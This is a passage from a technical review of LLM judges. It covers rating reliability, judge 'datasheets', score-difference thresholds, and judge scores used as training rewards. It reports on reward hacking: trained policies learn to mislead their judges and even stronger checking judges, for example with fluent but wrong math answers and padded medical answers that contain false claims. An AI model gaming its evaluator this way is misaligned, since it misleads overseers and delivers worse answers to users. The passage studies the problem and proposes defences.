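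Low marginal reliability may reflect the data or the rating scale rather than the judge's ability, although Choi and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". In their own results, all seven judges had marginal reliabilities of only 0.34 to 0.53 when deciding whether Topical-Chat replies were understandable. It is more likely that almost all the replies were understandable, or that a yes-or-no scale was too coarse, than that all seven models couldn't recognize an understandable reply. On the same dataset, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point scale raised GPT-4o's marginal reliability for naturalness from 0.57 to 0.95.

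Their method has no pass mark, so it avoids the problem with the dependability index. But a marginal reliability of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of ratings are correct.

The method has a form of the same problem as Livingston–Lewis accuracy. The "true" value it compares ratings with isn't the correct one, because hidden quality is estimated from the judge's own ratings. If a judge rates longer outputs higher under all four wordings, the model will estimate higher quality for longer outputs, and the judge can pass both checks. The comparison with people should catch this, but the Wasserstein distance may not.

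Zhu recommends reporting a judge's error rates against correct labels. Claude Haiku wrongly accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite.

Developers without labels can measure a judge's sensitivity to wording by having it grade the same outputs with several paraphrased instructions, though three paraphrases give only a rough estimate. In Zhu's simulations, the reliability averaged 0.87, but figures from individual studies mostly fell between 0.67 and 0.99.

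### A datasheet for judges

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) propose testing a judge the way engineers test a sensor. A light sensor's dark current is the signal it produces in complete darkness. They define the equivalent for a judge as how often it names a winner when the two answers are identical or both blank, even though it can always call a tie.

The datasheet also reports three other measurements:

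- Sensitivity is how often the judge picks the better answer when one answer contains more of the required points. The answers contain from zero to five points, so the test can show how small a difference the judge detects.
- False preference is how often the judge names a winner when both answers contain the same points in different words. The datasheet reports position bias separately from a steady preference for one wording.
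- The tie criterion is how readily the judge calls a tie, and how much this changes under stricter instructions.

Llama-3.1-8B first appeared to have a dark current of 0.667, but this figure combined results for ordinary text with results for unusual inputs such as blank answers. In 40 comparisons of identical ordinary texts, Llama never named a winner. It did name winners between equally good answers with different wording, but its choices often depended on the order of the answers.

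Qwen2.5-32B had few false preferences of either kind. Stricter instructions about ties removed them but also made it call a tie on many pairs that differed by one point, although it still detected differences of five points. The stricter prompt made the judge more cautious without making it better at telling answers apart.

Usami and colleagues then used 102 pairs from RewardBench 2 and showed each pair in both orders, for 204 verdicts per row:

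| Judge | Instructions | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Neutral | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strict | 177 | 15 | 12 |

(One strict verdict from Qwen2.5-32B was unreadable.)

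For Qwen2.5-32B, strict instructions prevented 19 wrong verdicts but also 48 right ones. That could be worthwhile if a wrong winner does much more harm than a tie. Under strict instructions, the other three judges gave fewer right verdicts and slightly more wrong ones.

Dark current differed little between these judges. On 102 pairs of identical outputs, GPT-OSS-120B named a winner twice under neutral instructions, and every other combination of judge and instructions called only ties. A judge that always called a tie would also have zero dark current, so the measure is useful only alongside sensitivity.

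A judge's average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on one type of prompt. In another test, on 485 pairs, Qwen3.5-35B had zero dark current and was right 86% of the time under neutral instructions. On prompts that test precise instruction-following, it was right only 59% of the time, and strict instructions lowered this to 38%.

### How large a score difference must be

Yagubyan's repeated ratings give a rough idea of how far apart two scores must be to reflect a real difference. Ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on the ten-point scale, so a single rating has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points.

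A comparison includes the error in both ratings. The standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 0.60, or 0.85, which gives a margin of about 1.7 points. An 8 and a 9 from single ratings are therefore weak evidence that one answer is better. Averaging k ratings of each answer divides the margin by √k:

| Ratings of each answer | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.37 |
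| 50 | 0.23 |

The average gap between the two answers in Yagubyan's pairs was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Detecting a gap of 0.19 would take about 77 ratings of each answer, and detecting a gap of 0.36 about 22.

These thresholds come from two small judges with quite different reliabilities, so other judges will need their own. A developer can estimate a judge's random error by having it rate each output in a sample about ten times. The thresholds cover only random error, so a difference above them may still come from a bias, such as higher ratings for outputs with headings.

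## Judge scores used as training rewards

Developers can also use a judge's scores as the reward for training another model, called the policy. The usual method is GRPO, the algorithm used to train J1.

Using a judge's scores as training rewards tests the judge harder than a fixed benchmark does, because training pushes the policy toward responses the judge overrates. Suppose a policy generates eight responses that all deserve a 5, and the judge gives seven of them a 5 and the eighth an 8. The eighth has an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38, so training reinforces whatever made the eighth different. If the judge makes this mistake on one response in a thousand, it will barely affect the judge's benchmark results. But a policy can generate more than a million responses during training, and each one that triggers the mistake makes similar responses more likely. Researchers call it reward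 hacking when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that benchmark accuracy can be misleading because, during training, a judge scores only the policy's current outputs, which may differ considerably from those in the benchmark.

Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones because a policy can't learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final mathematics accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although a different model collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped. In another, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded one particular word lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

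### Mathematics with hidden answers

Reward hacking is easiest to measure when researchers know the correct answers and hide them from the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this with school mathematics problems. The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, before and after 150 training steps, on problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before | Answers accepted, after | Answers correct, before | Answers correct, after |
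|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

This policy barely improved even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the judges don't explain its lack of progress. They do seem to have caused the large drops, which didn't happen when correct answers were rewarded. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about five points when rewarded for correct answers but showed no detectable gain with any judge.

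The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent. For example, the 7B judge accepted one in which the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

### Small judges trained to copy a strong one

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard for requests without an answer key. GPT-OSS-120B rated responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its ratings from about 164,000 examples. Policies then trained with the small judges' scores as rewards, and GPT-OSS-120B rated their responses to 1,000 new prompts. These ratings were meant to reveal whether a policy had merely learned to exploit a small judge.

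Some of the small judges learned to give only a rating. The others learned to reason first, by imitating the standard's reasoning traces and then through reinforcement learning with this reward:

r = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

Here ŝ is the small judge's rating, s is the standard's rating, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the standard gives a 7, a judge that gives a 6 earns 0.99 and a judge that gives a 3 earns 0.80. An invalid rating earns −1. Unlike J1's reward for a correct verdict, this reward gives partial credit for a rating close to the standard's. The reinforcement learning mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

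The policy's reward was the judge's average rating, as in G-Eval, which avoids most of the ties that whole-number ratings would produce.

After fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the standard about equally well on a fixed test of 738 examples. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.878 for a 14B judge without reasoning, compared with 0.859 for a 4B judge and 0.893 for an 8B judge with reasoning.

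The judges behaved very differently in training. Liu and colleagues trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum rating of 9 from the judge used to train them, while the standard's ratings of them fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model didn't prevent the fall at any of the four penalty strengths they tried.

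Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges received high scores from both the training judge and the standard. The standard's ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply.

### Why the high scores were misleading

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it had learned a consistent way of misleading the standard judge as well, so the high ratings don't establish that reasoning judges succeeded. The sudden rise in ratings probably came when the policies discovered this method. The judge's prompt already warned against responses written to win high scores, and several attempts to strengthen the warning didn't help.

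The same policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, also scored highly on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. It won 89.6% of these comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% of the technical ones, also by misleading GPT-4.1.

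Arena-Hard did not reveal the problem, even though it uses a different judge, different prompts and pairwise comparison instead of ratings. People found it only by reading the responses. A developer who checks a policy with a second, stronger judge could therefore be misled in the same way.

### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues also varied how they trained the judges:

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | The standard's ratings of the policies |
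|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without the standard's traces | 0.851 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without the standard's traces | 0.860 | Fell |
| 8B, short traces (43 tokens on average) | 0.799 | Fell in the worst cases |
| 8B, medium traces (200 tokens) | 0.860 | Better, but below the long traces |
| 4B, long traces | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
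| 8B, long traces (982 tokens) | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |

The standard's reasoning traces were essential, and longer traces helped. Rubrics did not replace them. When the standard wrote a rubric for each prompt, the 14B judge had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained on its scores still learned to exploit it.

One plausible explanation is that the traces passed on the standard's weaknesses along with its skill. A non-reasoning judge makes different mistakes, which the standard can recognize. A judge that has learned to reason like the standard probably shares more of its mistakes, so a policy that exploits the judge also exploits the standard. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly.

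In the last column, "better" means rated higher by GPT-OSS-120B, a judge that at least one policy had learned to mislead. The table therefore shows which small judges are good stand-ins for GPT-OSS-120B, but not which ones lead to better responses for users.

### The gap between fixed tests and training

In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues also found that judges with similar benchmark accuracy can have very different effects when used for training. They compared two reasoning judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. When they trained the same 8B policy with each judge, its average score on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

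Lai and colleagues suggest that RRM was more often right for the wrong reason. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. Depending on the benchmark, the judge's explanation missed the real reason in 37% to 62% of RRM's correct verdicts, compared with 20% to 40% of Qwen's. A judge that picks the kinder answer because it has bullet points will score well on a benchmark where kinder answers happen to have them, but training on its scores will teach a policy to write bullet points. The comparison covers only two judges, so other differences between them could also explain the collapse.

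Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts may worsen its explanations. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B that way, its accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks, but the share of correct verdicts with a bad explanation rose too, from 40% to 47% on one of them. When the reward also required the explanation to match, that share fell to 29%.

Testing a judge before training can reveal little about how badly it will fail during training. Wang's three judges, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all looked fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.89. At a fixed threshold, the OLMo judge accepted 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers before training and 89% late in training. The figures were 28% and 76% for Llama, and 16% and 47% for Qwen. The AUC ranking did predict which judge would accept the fewest wrong answers late in training.

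A less accurate judge can produce a better policy when its scores are used as training rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared grading rubric criteria as true or false with rating them from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0-to-10 ratings were less accurate in all four settings but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings tie less often and so give GRPO more to learn from. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

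Benchmarks predict some uses of a judge better than others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a judge's score on its benchmark strongly predicted how well the judge picked the best of several finished responses. Training results also depended on whether the judge and the policy came from the same model family.

### Rubric scores as rewards

Grading one criterion at a time doesn't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions and compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. They looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

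Using a stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%, though its preference isn't ground truth either. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, so the policy learned to write long answers that covered more points and contained more false claims.

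### RaRE: two judges instead of one

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, asked how much the choice of judge matters when the rubrics stay the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges, each of which read the whole rubric and gave one rating. They then tried pairs of judges, using a method they call RaRE. GPT-4o-mini graded the resulting policies on the English part of HealthBench:

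| Judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

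Changing only the judge changed the score by 0.043, about half the gain over the untrained model from training with the best single judge. Using the unweighted average of the Gemini and DeepSeek scores gave a result between the two.

RaRE makes two changes to the plain average. It first computes the average and variance of each judge's score distribution, and weights the judge by 1 / (1 + variance). If one judge puts all its probability on 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. If the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

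RaRE then drops responses on which the judges' scores differ by more than a threshold (for medicine, 1.2 points on the five-point scale). It does this by replacing the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to that prompt, which gives the response zero advantage, so it does not train the policy.

Weighting by confidence wasn't enough, as one disputed response shows. The question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required responses to say they should not, but this one argued that they could. DeepSeek rated it 1.96 and GPT-4o-mini 4.99. A rating that close to 5 means GPT-4o-mini was almost certain, so weighting would have given its mistake nearly full weight. In four such training runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped responses.

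GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, so Liu, Harrington and colleagues regraded the responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. RaRE still came first, with 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single judge. On the science questions in GPQA, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

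The medical result may also be less reliable than it looks. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 of the scale's range cut the score on a validation set from 0.365 to 0.235, well below the score with no dropping (0.331). Such a large fall from a small change suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, and the confidence intervals for HealthBench cover only the choice of prompts, not the variation between runs. RaRE's weighting also needs token probabilities, which DeepSeek V3.1 stopped returning before the project was finished.

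Like any panel, RaRE can't detect a mistake that its judges share. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a policy on school mathematics until its judge passed 94% of its answers, although only 20% were right. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three did, still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Using such a panel as the reward didn't solve the problem. RaRE's policies also trained for only 100 steps, while those of Liu and colleagues took at least 700 to find the weakness they shared with the standard.

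Zhou cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1% by making it commit to its own answer before it used the policy's. The method still protected against wrong answers when Zhou used it as the training reward. It works only for questions with a single right answer that the judge can usually find.
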